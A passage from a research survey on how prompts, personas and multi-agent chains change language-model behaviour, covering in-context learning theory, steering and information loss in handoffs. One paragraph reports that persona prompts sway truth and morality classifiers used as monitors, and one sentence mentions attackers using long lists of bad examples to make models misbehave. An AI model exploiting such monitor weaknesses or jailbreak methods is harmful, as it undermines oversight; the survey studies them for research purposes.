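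Their patching test is better evidence that depth matters for some behaviour. In 16 of the 17 models, restoring the five most changed layers to their state without the system prompt had a larger effect on how much of the output looked like code than restoring the five least changed layers. The test used ten programming tasks and doesn't show what happens inside a model when it refuses or complies with a request.

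Features show more specifically what a persona changes. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared three settings in Gemma-3-4B. The model answered as the ordinary assistant, played one of four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog), or wrote a story with characters. They dropped features that were rare, that were about equally active in every setting, or that depended on exact wording, such as whether the prompt said "You are" or "Respond as". This left 108, 225 and 196 features at layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34. They then increased and decreased each feature to see how the text changed.

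At those three layers, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 of these features with the roles, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the story setting. One feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every role, including the dog. The roles became more distinct in later layers, as features for tone and subject matter appeared, such as "friendly" for the teacher and "analytical" for the robot. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role adds to the assistant instead of replacing it, and that characters in stories lack this common core of features.

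The contrast with stories may be partly due to the prompts. The assistant and the roles received mostly the same emotional messages from a user, whereas the story prompts asked for a story about an everyday concept. A feature for comforting the user is unlikely to be active when no user is upset. But the prompts probably don't explain the whole contrast, because in the interventions, increasing most of the features for assistant-like traits changed how the roles spoke but not how the story characters spoke.

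Two features at layer 9 seemed to switch the model between speaking as a character and describing one from outside. Danilov and colleagues call the first state Immersive Simulation Mode. One of the features was active in every requested story and in nearly all samples for three of the roles. It was active in only 45% of samples for the English teacher, who talks most like the assistant, and in 4.3% for the assistant itself. Decreasing its activation made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a part. The feature was occasionally active without a role-play prompt, most often when the user expressed stress (23%) or anger (16%), and some of these answers included stage directions.

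A persona can also change how concepts relate to one another. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told Llama-3.1-8B to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican". They recorded hidden states for 9,493 common words and built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, each the average difference between the hidden states of ten pairs of opposite words. With no system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words on the liberal side also tended to be on the good side (a correlation of 0.75), and under the conservative persona, words on the conservative side did (0.79).

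Eight models changed in similar ways, and the changes resembled the differences between simple word models that the researchers trained on liberal and conservative texts (average correlation 0.64). To test whether the new arrangement affects behaviour, the researchers pushed hidden states along one axis and measured how the model's judgments changed on another. Each persona's own arrangement predicted these side effects better than the opposite persona's did (0.59 versus 0.44 for the liberal persona, and 0.74 versus 0.57 for the conservative one).

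A persona in the prompt can change the output of classifiers used as monitors. Kozlowski and colleagues trained three kinds of truth and morality classifiers on uncontroversial statements, with no persona. The classifiers stayed accurate on similar statements under both the liberal and conservative personas, though the truth classifier built on SAE features fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative one. On controversial statements, the ratings depended heavily on the persona. For moral positions that conservatives usually hold, the classifiers' median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

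The classifiers took their readings at the last token before the answer, so they may have detected what the persona was about to endorse rather than what the model would otherwise represent as true or right. Either way, the result matters to a developer who relies on a truth monitor, because the only change was a short instruction to adopt a viewpoint.

### Features and geometry compared

Format wrappers left only 38% of active features in common, while minimal system prompts changed the arrangement of hidden states in fewer than 5% of layers. These results can both be true because CKA doesn't detect a shift that is the same for every text, even though such a shift can switch many features on or off. For example, if a shift lowers one feature's score by 0.5 in every text, the feature becomes inactive where its score was 0.3 but stays active where it was 2. The list of active features changes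 for some texts, but the distances between their hidden states stay the same.

The studies also used different prompts, and Mei and Ma examined single tokens while Usama and Chang examined all the tokens of a question. Some of the features that appeared or disappeared may have been just above or below their cutoffs, a known weakness of SAEs. We therefore can't tell how much of the redistribution is a common shift and how much is a real rearrangement.

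Two very different methods support the affine map. An axis in the political study is a difference between hidden states, so a common shift cancels out, and rotation and uniform scaling leave the angles between axes unchanged. The changes in those angles must therefore come from something beyond the first two maps. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's patching results point to the same conclusion for questions about stories and pictures.

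The findings on personas are also compatible, because a role can keep many of the assistant's features while other features rearrange the hidden states in half the layers. Kozlowski and colleagues likewise note that the liberal and conservative arrangements remain very similar overall. For example, "lawyer" is still close to "attorney" in both.

Findings differ more on where in the model the change happens. Differences between instructions grew almost steadily with depth in all six of Cheng and Kriegeskorte's models, and in Gemma-3-4B the roles separated further at later layers. But Usama and Chang found the steepest drop in similarity in the first 6% of layers in Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, and in the last 6% in several other models. The models may actually differ, or the measures may respond to different parts of the change.

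A direct test would be to fit a translation to one model's hidden states, subtract it, and count how many features still change. Llama-3.1-8B would be convenient because it has public SAEs and both kinds of study have already used it. If few features still changed, most of the redistribution would be a common shift, which a theory of prompting could describe with a single vector.

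## Is there a theory that predicts what a prompt or a sequence of prompts will do?

No theory can yet predict a language model's response from the text of a new prompt, but several cover part of the problem. The most successful treats a prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model should continue. Given some measurements of a model, it can predict how many examples a prompt needs to change that model's behaviour. Other theories describe a prompt as a temporary change to the model's weights, or calculate how errors grow over a series of steps. Formal notations for prompts and chains specify what text each call receives, but they don't predict the model's output.

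### Prompts as evidence

Suppose a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". A language model will probably continue with "Polish", although "a physicist" would be just as true. Picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that each training document follows a hidden "concept", such as the usual order of facts in a biography. A model has to infer the concept to predict the next word well, and it infers one from a prompt in the same way.

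With two possible concepts, $c$ and $c'$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of $c$ after the prompt $x$:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}{p(x\mid c)\,p(c)+p(x\mid c')\,p(c')}.$$

Let $c$ be "state the nationality" and $c'$ "state the occupation", and suppose the model initially gives nationality a probability of 20%. If each example is three times as likely under $c$ as under $c'$, the odds of nationality start at 1 to 4 and triple with every example. The probability of nationality rises to 43%, 69%, 87% and 95% after one, two, three and four examples. The model's prediction is an average over the concepts, weighted by these probabilities. If "Polish" has a probability of 90% under nationality and zero under occupation, its overall probability rises from 18% with no examples to 78% with three.

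A list of examples is an odd kind of text, however, because biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still identify the right concept $\theta^*$ if, for every other concept $\theta$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens in an example, and $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average evidence against $\theta$ from the $j$-th token. The right-hand side is an upper bound on how misleading the unnatural jumps can be. If the condition holds, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. Longer examples help, even if the extra tokens are in the question rather than the answer.

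The proof assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple random processes in which each hidden state depends only on the one before. It also assumes that the model has learned this distribution perfectly and that the right concept is in the family that generated the training text. Xie and colleagues tested the theory on artificial text with five concepts. Small networks became more accurate with more and longer examples, and they failed when the training text had only one concept or the prompt used a new one, much as the theory suggests.

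Other results from the same experiments are harder to explain. Putting the same four examples in a different order changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, even though the calculation about Marie Curie gives the same odds in any order. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about an unlimited number of examples, but real prompts are short. In one comparison, an older type of network called an LSTM answered 96% of prompts correctly, while a 12-layer transformer answered only 81% correctly, although the LSTM was slightly worse at predicting the artificial text. A theory based only on the training text can't explain that difference.

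Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without touching the prompt. In activation steering, they add a multiple $m$ of some direction to the hidden state while the model runs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined both methods in one formula. If a linear probe can read a concept from the hidden state, then moving the state along the concept's direction changes the log odds (the logarithm of the odds) by the same amount whatever the text. This is like changing the prior probability $p(c)$, while examples add evidence. With $N$ examples, the formula is

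$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant $b$ is the model's initial leaning, $a$ is the strength of steering, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ determine how much the examples count. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the two concepts are equally probable:

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

For example, with $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, it takes 16 examples without steering, nine with steering that adds 1 to the log odds, and four with steering that adds 2.

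Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five personas such as a narcissist and a moral nihilist. The prompts contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions, each with the answer the persona would give. They fitted the four constants to the model's average behaviour at some steering strengths and predicted its behaviour at others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the results, and 0.97 for the crossover point $N^*$. Such predictions matter for safety because a model's behaviour can change suddenly, and attackers have used long lists of bad examples to make models misbehave.

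This is impressive, but the formula needs measurements on the same model and persona before it can predict anything. It also accounts for the number of examples but not their content. Bayes' rule with independent examples would give $\alpha=0$, but the researchers included the exponent because earlier work had found that each additional example has less effect. The formula covers only two concepts at a time. Steering worked only at moderate strengths and usually in one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

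Steering is also a translation in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's sense, because it adds the same vector for every text. The formula has nothing like the affine map they needed to describe how a new instruction rearranges texts relative to one another.

### Prompts as temporary weight changes

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a prompt has exactly the same effect on a model's output as a certain change to its weights would. The prompt leaves the actual weights unchanged, unlike fine-tuning, which teaches a model by changing them.

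Take a single transformer block and ignore the residual additions. Let $a$ be the attention output for the last token when the context is missing, and $a_C$ the output when the context is there. The MLP first multiplies this output by a matrix $W$. To get the same result without the context, we need a change $\Delta W$ such that $(W+\Delta W)\,a = W a_C$. The smallest one is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}.$$

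Since $a^\top a=\|a\|^2$, multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives exactly the missing part, $W(a_C-a)$. The change has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. With the residual additions, the block also needs an extra vector, which resembles a steering vector.

Suppose that $W$ is the two-by-two identity matrix, $a=(2,0)$ and $a_C=(2,1)$. Then

$$W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},$$

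which turns $(2,0)$ into $(2,1)$, as required. Now suppose the same context changes another token's attention output from $(0,2)$ to $(1,2)$. The new matrix leaves $(0,2)$ as it is, so this token needs a different weight change. An exact translation of a prompt into weights therefore has to be recomputed for every token the model writes.

Calculating $\Delta W$ also requires $a_C$, which we get by running the attention layer on the full prompt, and by then there is little left to predict. The equation holds for any prompt and almost any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model, so it can't explain why some prompts work better than others. Dherin and colleagues write the successive weight changes, one per context token, as steps of gradient descent, the standard training method, but they point out that any sequence of added updates can be written that way. Their experiments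 are more informative about learning, because in transformers trained on linear regression (predicting a number from a weighted sum of inputs), the implied weight changes were similar to those from fine-tuning on the same examples.

They came closest to a prediction with a "thought patch", a single weight change fitted to up to 100 queries that share a context. In a one-layer transformer on linear regression, the patch also worked on new queries, and it worked better when fitted to more queries. A patch like this for a language model would be very useful because it would summarise a prompt's effect on questions nobody has asked yet. Later work has extended the exact result but has not produced such a patch. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for the more complicated blocks of Google's Gemma models.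 *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) examines how the weight changes vary between token positions and blocks, again on linear regression, and leaves models trained on language to future work.

### When written reasoning helps and when it hurts

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematically when chain-of-thought prompting helps. In its framework, a chain rule splits a hard problem into easier questions, each built from the earlier questions and answers, and the model answers them in turn. For example, a chain rule could split $7\cdot26$ into $7\cdot2=14$, $10\cdot14=140$, $7\cdot6=42$ and $140+42=182$. A model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition could then solve a kind of problem it had never seen.

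Let $f$ be the model and $g$ a perfect answerer. For a problem $x$, let $q_f$ be the final question the model reaches, and $q_g$ the final question it would reach if all the earlier answers were correct. With $\ell$ measuring the size of an error, the average error satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\ell\big(f(q_f),g(x)\big)\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\ell\big(f(q_f),f(q_g)\big)+\mathbb E\,\ell\big(f(q_g),g(q_g)\big).$$

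The first term on the right is the error from reaching the wrong final question, and the second is the error on the correct one. If the model computes $7\cdot2=15$, it adds 150 and 42 and answers 192. The addition is correct, so the second term is zero for this problem and the first is 10. Reasoning in steps helps when the final questions are similar to the training data, which keeps the second term small, but it hurts when early mistakes grow.

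How fast they grow depends on two numbers. A small change in a question can change the model's answer by at most $\phi$ times as much, and a small change in the earlier questions and answers can change the next question by at most $\delta$ times as much. If $\phi\ge1$ or $\delta\le1$, the worst-case error after $K$ steps contains the factor

$$1+\phi\delta+(\phi\delta)^2+\dots+(\phi\delta)^{K-2}.$$

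With ten steps and $\delta=1$, this is about 2 for $\phi=0.5$, 9 for $\phi=1$ and 511 for $\phi=2$. In the remaining case, where $\phi<1<\delta$, errors can grow exponentially even if the product is below 1, because the chain rule can enlarge a mistake in one question when it builds the next. Without limits such as $\phi$ and $\delta$, a model can be almost perfect on each question and still have the largest possible error at the end.

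Zhang and colleagues proved that no smaller bound holds for all systems with the same limits. To apply the bound to a language model, we would need to know $\phi$ and $\delta$, which requires a way to measure the distance between two texts. Adding one word, such as "never", can reverse the right diagnosis, so a good model may need a large $\phi$. The analysis also assumes a fixed number of steps, a known chain rule and no random sampling.

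Splitting the error in two is still useful for the incident-report chain. The first part is the error the diagnosing call makes when it gets a perfect summary. The second is how much its diagnosis changes when it gets the actual summary instead. An engineer could measure both, but would first have to choose which of many good 150-word summaries to treat as perfect.

### Notations for prompts and chains

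Published descriptions of agents often mix the design with programming details, which makes it hard to tell how two agents differ. Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026), in *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling*, proposed a notation for this. Greek letters stand for pieces of text, a dot joins them, and a function $\mathbf S$ sends the result to a model and returns its output. If $\rho$ is the incident report, $\iota_1$ and $\iota_2$ are the two instructions, $\sigma$ is the summary and $\alpha$ is the diagnosis, then the chain is

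$$\sigma=\mathbf S(\iota_1\cdot\rho),\qquad \alpha=\mathbf S(\iota_2\cdot\sigma)=\mathbf S\big(\iota_2\cdot\mathbf S(\iota_1\cdot\rho)\big).$$

The formula shows that only the summarising call receives the report. If engineers also gave the report to the diagnosing call, the formula would be $\mathbf S(\iota_2\cdot\sigma\cdot\rho)$, which describes a different design even if both have the same name. The notation doesn't specify what $\mathbf S$ returns, so we have to run the model to find out whether the summary mentions the valve, or whether $\mathbf S(\sigma\cdot\iota_2)$ gives the same diagnosis as $\mathbf S(\iota_2\cdot\sigma)$.

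Jia and colleagues used the notation to compare two designs. ReAct agents reason before each action, while MLDT agents start by breaking the task down into three levels. Their formulas are almost identical, since both designs use an extra call to add text to the prompt. The designs differ in what the call requests and how often it runs, and Jia and colleagues concluded that the difference lies mainly in the prompts. They then tested both on simulated puzzles in which a monkey has to move boxes to reach a banana. On a hard puzzle, ReAct succeeded in 53 of 100 trials and MLDT in none, even though their formulas are so similar.

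The notation did help them find improvements. The formula for ReAct shows that it reasons at every step, even when the next action is obvious, so they made reasoning optional. This raised success on a medium puzzle from 87% to 97%. They then added a tool for taking notes, and success fell to 81%, a drop they could not have predicted from the formulas.

A more abstract approach uses category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull et al., 2024) describes AI models with string diagrams, where boxes represent processes and wires represent what passes between them. What each box computes is specified separately. The incident-report chain would have one box per call and a wire for the summary passed between them. The paper also draws a simplified transformer this way, so the same language could in principle describe both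 the chain and what happens inside a call.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use these diagrams to define what makes a good explanation. One can explain a box by its place in the diagram ($I_S$) or by what it is observed to compute ($I_C$), and the two must agree:

$$I_S = I_C\circ[\![\cdot]\!],$$

where $[\![\cdot]\!]$ assigns each box its actual computation. If someone labels the first box "keeps the cause of the failure" but the call drops page 31, the explanation fails. It must also be detailed enough to reconstruct what each box computes to within an error $\epsilon$. Of the explanations that meet these conditions, the best is the one with the shortest description. Splitting a box into simpler parts is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the model by more than it adds to the work of interpreting the parts.

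This is a standard for judging explanations and doesn't predict what a prompt will do. Gauderis and colleagues argue that reconstructing every component also recovers the behaviour of the whole. That is true if the reconstructions are exact. But Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that small errors in each reconstruction can make the whole very wrong unless the steps are stable, so checking the components one by one may not be enough.

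### Frames, salience and construal

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, try to predict the direction of a prompt's effect using three ideas from cognitive semantics, a branch of linguistics. A prompt can set the criterion for a judgment (its frame), draw attention to certain information (salience), or present the input as a certain kind of task (construal).

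They tested each idea on a different task with three small models. In the first task, the model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and some prompts told it to focus on one of these relations. In the second task, it checked claims against evidence, and one prompt told it to select the evidence first. In the third task, it answered questions that require several facts, and prompts described the question as a comparison or as being about a linking fact.

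| Model | Share of contradictions recognised, neutral prompt → contradiction prompt | Evidence score (0 to 1), neutral prompt → evidence-first prompt | Change in combined answer-and-facts score when the prompt matches the type of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 29% → 45% | 0.10 → 0.13 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81% → 97% | 0.91 → 0.88 | −0.014 |
| Mistral-7B | 19% → 45% | 0.60 → 0.62 | −0.002 |

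As expected, frames that focused on a relation made the models recognise more cases of it in eight of the nine combinations of model and relation. But even without a theory, we would expect a model told to look for contradictions to report more of them. Many of the extra reports were wrong, and under the contradiction prompt SmolLM2 correctly identified only 1% of the pairs with neither relation, down from 22%. The results for salience and construal were much weaker. Asking for evidence first made the best of the three models slightly worse at selecting it, and describing the question correctly didn't help any model on average. Kim and colleagues used only a few hand-written prompts, so other wordings might give different results.

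This account could be combined with the Bayesian one, because a frame looks a lot like a change in the prior. If it is one, the contradiction prompt should shift the log odds of "contradiction" by about the same amount for every pair of sentences. Researchers could check this using the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

### Why composition is hard

A theory of prompts would be much more powerful if it could predict a whole prompt's effect from the effects of its parts. Suppose an engineer has ten optional sentences for the diagnosing call's prompt. If each sentence always changed the log odds of "operator error" by a fixed amount, the engineer could predict the results of all 1,024 combinations from eleven measurements, one with none of the sentences and one with each sentence alone. Bigelow and colleagues' formula has this additive form, and it works well for examples of one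 kind combined with steering.

The effects of ordinary sentences don't add up like this. "The alarm log shows that the operator silenced the alarm" might raise the log odds of operator error by 2. "That alarm log belongs to a different pump" should have no effect by itself, since there is no log for it to refer to. Together, the two sentences should also have no effect, although their separate effects add up to 2. A good model has to let one sentence cancel the effect of another, so better training wouldn't make the effects additive.

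Attention lets the hidden state of each token depend on every earlier token. Jia and colleagues write that a model interprets the entire context as "a single holistic instruction". Dherin and colleagues hope to represent passages of a prompt as mathematical operators that combine when the passages are joined. We could then use algebra to check whether the order of the passages matters. But in their formula, the weight change for a passage depends on the rest of the context and on the token being processed, so we can't calculate it once and reuse it in other prompts.

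Sampling causes a different problem. The notation $\sigma=\mathbf S(\iota_1\cdot\rho)$ looks as if the report had one summary, but the summarising call can write a different one each time. There is at least an exact rule for combining the two calls, provided that the diagnosing call receives nothing about the incident except the summary:

$$p(\alpha\mid\rho)=\sum_{\sigma}p(\sigma\mid\iota_1\cdot\rho)\;p(\alpha\mid\iota_2\cdot\sigma).$$

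The sum runs over all possible summaries. With 200 tokens per summary and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{940}$ of them, so in practice we have to sample them or group them. Suppose 70% of summaries mention the valve, and the diagnosing call names the valve as the cause 95% of the time when the summary mentions it and 5% of the time when it doesn't. The chain then names the valve as the cause in $0.7\times0.95+0.3\times0.05=68\%$ of runs. If we looked only at the most probable summary, and it mentioned the valve, we would predict 95%.

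Even this calculation depends on grouping the summaries correctly. If a summary mentions the valve only as part of routine maintenance, the diagnosing call might still name the operator as the cause. We could put such summaries in a third group, but we would only know to do so after seeing how the diagnosing call responds to them.

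## What information is lost when one call hands its output to the next?

Mathematically, a summary can't contain more information about the right answer than the text it summarises, so the best possible reader would do at least as well with all the evidence in one call as with a chain. Real models often do worse with a long text than with a good summary of it, so experiments comparing single calls with chains have mixed results. Whether a handoff helps depends on what the message leaves out and on how badly the next call would have handled the full text.

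### Counting what a summary keeps

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of an unknown answer $Y$ is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

Suppose the pump failure has four equally likely possible causes: a backwards valve, a worn bearing, a wrong setting in the control software, or a failed software update. The entropy is 2 bits, so the answers to two yes-or-no questions can identify the cause. If one cause had a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy would be about 0.24 bits.

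The mutual information between the answer and a message $M$ is the average amount by which the message reduces this uncertainty:

$$I(Y;M) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid M).$$

If the full incident report $C$ is enough to identify the cause, $I(Y;C)$ is 2 bits. A summary $M$ that gives only "hardware" or "software" leaves two equally likely causes, so $I(Y;M)$ is 1 bit. The best possible guess is right 100% of the time with the report and 50% of the time with the summary.

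The data processing inequality generalises this:

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

provided that the message depends on the answer only through $C$. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, derive the same conclusion for error rates. Anyone who has the full report could write the summary, put the report away, and answer as the best reader of the summary would. The best use of the report is therefore at least as good as the best use of the summary. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) extends this to any network of agents without loops, and concludes that hierarchies of agents are needed only because of constraints such as the limited length of a prompt.

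A short message can keep all the information about the cause. "The valve was fitted backwards" keeps both bits, although it drops nearly all of the forty pages. Messages that carry the same number of bits can also lead to different success rates. A summary that includes the cause half the time and otherwise contains nothing useful also carries 1 bit on average, but the best guess is then right 62.5% of the time instead of 50%.

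### Why a real model may do better with less

Suppose the diagnosing call finds the cause in the full report only 40% of the time, perhaps because it pays little attention to page 31 among the forty pages. If it makes perfect use of the "hardware" or "software" summary, it is right 50% of the time. The success rate rises even though the summary contains half the information. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a better reader would have found the cause in the full report every time.

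To describe such cases, researchers distinguish the information in a text from the part that a limited reader can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines the second quantity relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed readers. If $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)$ is the lowest average uncertainty that any reader in the family can reach with the text $Z$, the usable information is

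$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z).$$

Processing can increase usable information. Take two random bits and let $Y$ be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Together the bits determine $Y$, so they contain 1 bit of ordinary information about it. A linear predictor, which can only weigh each bit separately and add the results, can't predict $Y$ better than chance, so the bits contain no usable information for it. If an earlier call compares the bits and passes on whether they differ, the linear predictor can use the full bit of information about $Y$. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) states that "information can be created purely through computation" when the observer's computing power is limited.

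Usable information is more realistic than ordinary entropy, but it generally doesn't obey the convenient rules that entropy does, such as $H(X,Y)=H(X)+H(Y\mid X)$. We also have no description of the family of readers that a particular language model belongs to, so we have to run the model to find out what it can use.

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, found the 40-and-50 pattern in a real chain. A small model read long patient records and summarised what was relevant to a question, and a larger model answered from the summary. With summarisers of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the chain scored four percentage points higher than GPT-4o did when it read the full records. On company financial reports, a chain with similar summarisers reached 97% of GPT-4o's accuracy.

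The summariser mattered more than the model that answered. On the patient records, replacing a Qwen-2.5 summariser of about 1 billion parameters with one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the answering model from 70 to 405 billion parameters added at most 12%. When the summary was at fault, it contained a wrong answer in 36% of cases, no answer in 33%, and an incomplete account in 30%. The data processing inequality doesn't distinguish between these errors, but the difference matters to an engineer because they affect the next call differently. A diagnosing call can request more information if the summary gives no cause, but nothing prompts it to do so if the summary confidently and wrongly attributes the fault to the operator.

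He, Narayan and colleagues also estimated how much information the summaries kept. For a summary $z$ of document $x$, they compared its probability given that document with its average probability over all $N$ documents in the sample:

$$\log_2 \frac{p(z\mid x)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} p(z\mid x_l)}.$$

The average of this over many summaries estimates $I(C;M)$, the information about the document, rather than $I(Y;M)$, the information about the answer. The estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 N$, which is 4 bits for 16 documents, because it measures how easily a summary can be traced to its document. A summary that gave only the incident report's serial number would probably get the top score but be useless for diagnosis. Such summaries were unlikely in the experiments because the summariser had seen the question, and the estimated bits per token correlated closely with perplexity, a measure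 of prediction error (correlation −0.84).

### Agents that know something the others don't

The theorem also stops applying if the message contains something that was never in $C$. The summarising call might open a maintenance database, or an agent might hold a document that no other agent has. Even a model's training can count as private evidence. If the summarising model has learned that this type of valve is often fitted backwards and the diagnosing model hasn't, the summary can include useful information that the report lacks.

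A team can gain from talking when its agents hold private evidence, but only if they mention it. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) tested this with five copies of Llama-3.1-8B that had to choose one of four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, but each saw only two of the six criteria that favoured the right one.

A single call with all the criteria chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The five agents were right 18.2% of the time after a three-round debate, which is worse than picking at random. Debate still beat a vote among agents that didn't communicate, which was right 1% of the time with about the same number of tokens. But replacing the agents' messages with messages about other questions raised accuracy to 24.8%, so reading one another's actual arguments apparently didn't help. Every agent mentioned both of its private criteria in only 6% of the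 questions.

The test used a small model, so stronger models may share evidence much better. The debate did better than isolated agents but far worse than one call with the whole file, so how valuable it looks depends on the comparison. Similarly, a team with a search tool should be compared with a single agent that has the same tool, because otherwise a gain may come from the tool and not from the team.

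### One agent against several at the same budget

A team of five agents usually makes at least five times as many calls as a single agent. To remove this advantage, Tran and Kiela limited both to the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. They tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions from the FRAMES and MuSiQue collections that required several linked facts.

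There were five team designs. In the sequential one, a planner split the question into steps, each worker passed its result to the next, and a final call wrote the answer. Another design gave the workers independent subtasks, and a third gave them different roles, such as solver and sceptic. In the debate design, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge chose one of the answers. The table gives average accuracy over all models and both collections.

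| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the first row because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, they count the single agent as the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. They call two systems indistinguishable if their confidence intervals overlap, which is a lenient test. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, for example, they count debate and the single agent as indistinguishable, though debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%.

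These results don't show that lost information caused the gap, because each worker also had only a share of the token budget. The ensemble caught up almost completely as the budget grew, which suggests that its agents had simply been short of tokens. But the sequential chain hardly improved once the budget passed 2,000 tokens, as we would expect if the handoffs were losing information.

An analysis of individual questions also supports this. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the sequential chain was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same kind of mistake in 9 of the 72.

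Tran and Kiela then damaged the context to test whether the chain would outperform a single agent that could no longer use that context well. With Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue, the single agent did better when they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but the sequential chain did better at 70%. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences didn't give the chain a lasting lead.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined what teams were compared with in nine published studies, including this one. In 123 comparisons, the team beat a single attempt by one model. In 53 of those, the advantage disappeared when the model's answer was chosen by a vote over several attempts. Against baselines with several attempts or a matched resource, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so these results aren't an estimate for the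 whole literature, but they are a good reason to distrust any reported gain over a single attempt.

### When is a shorter context worth the loss?

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, tried to put the benefit and the cost of a summary in one formula. They start from the observation that a chain whose messages contain everything can do whatever a single agent does. Any difference must then come from compression. Let $C$ be everything the first agent has accumulated, $M$ its message and $Y$ what the next agent has to work out. The loss of relevant information is $\Delta = I(Y;C)-I(Y;M)$ (leaving out the next agent's own instructions, which the full version includes). The gain from compression is

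$$G = H(C\mid M) - \beta\,\Delta.$$

The first term is the number of bits that the message removes. The coefficient $\beta$ is the number of removed bits that would make up for losing one relevant bit. If a message removes 900 bits of context and one of them was relevant, compression gives a net benefit as long as $\beta$ is below 900. Yu and colleagues argue that $\beta$ is larger for stronger models, because irrelevant context hinders them less and so they gain less from its removal.

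This idea comes from the information bottleneck, an older theory about compressing data while keeping what is relevant to a prediction. The formula follows algebraically from Yu and colleagues' definition of the gain, and the derivation doesn't connect $G$ to accuracy. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, $G is never negative, even for an empty message, which would be a bad summary. Nobody has measured $\beta$ for a model, so the theory predicts a pattern without giving specific values.

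Yu and colleagues tested the pattern by comparing a chain with a single agent that did the same subtasks in the same order but could see everything so far. They judged from the structure of each task whether a short message would be enough. The table shows the chain's advantage in percentage points.

| Task | Is a short message enough? | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
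| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | Yes | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts) | Yes | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| TravelPlanner, common-sense checks | Yes | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
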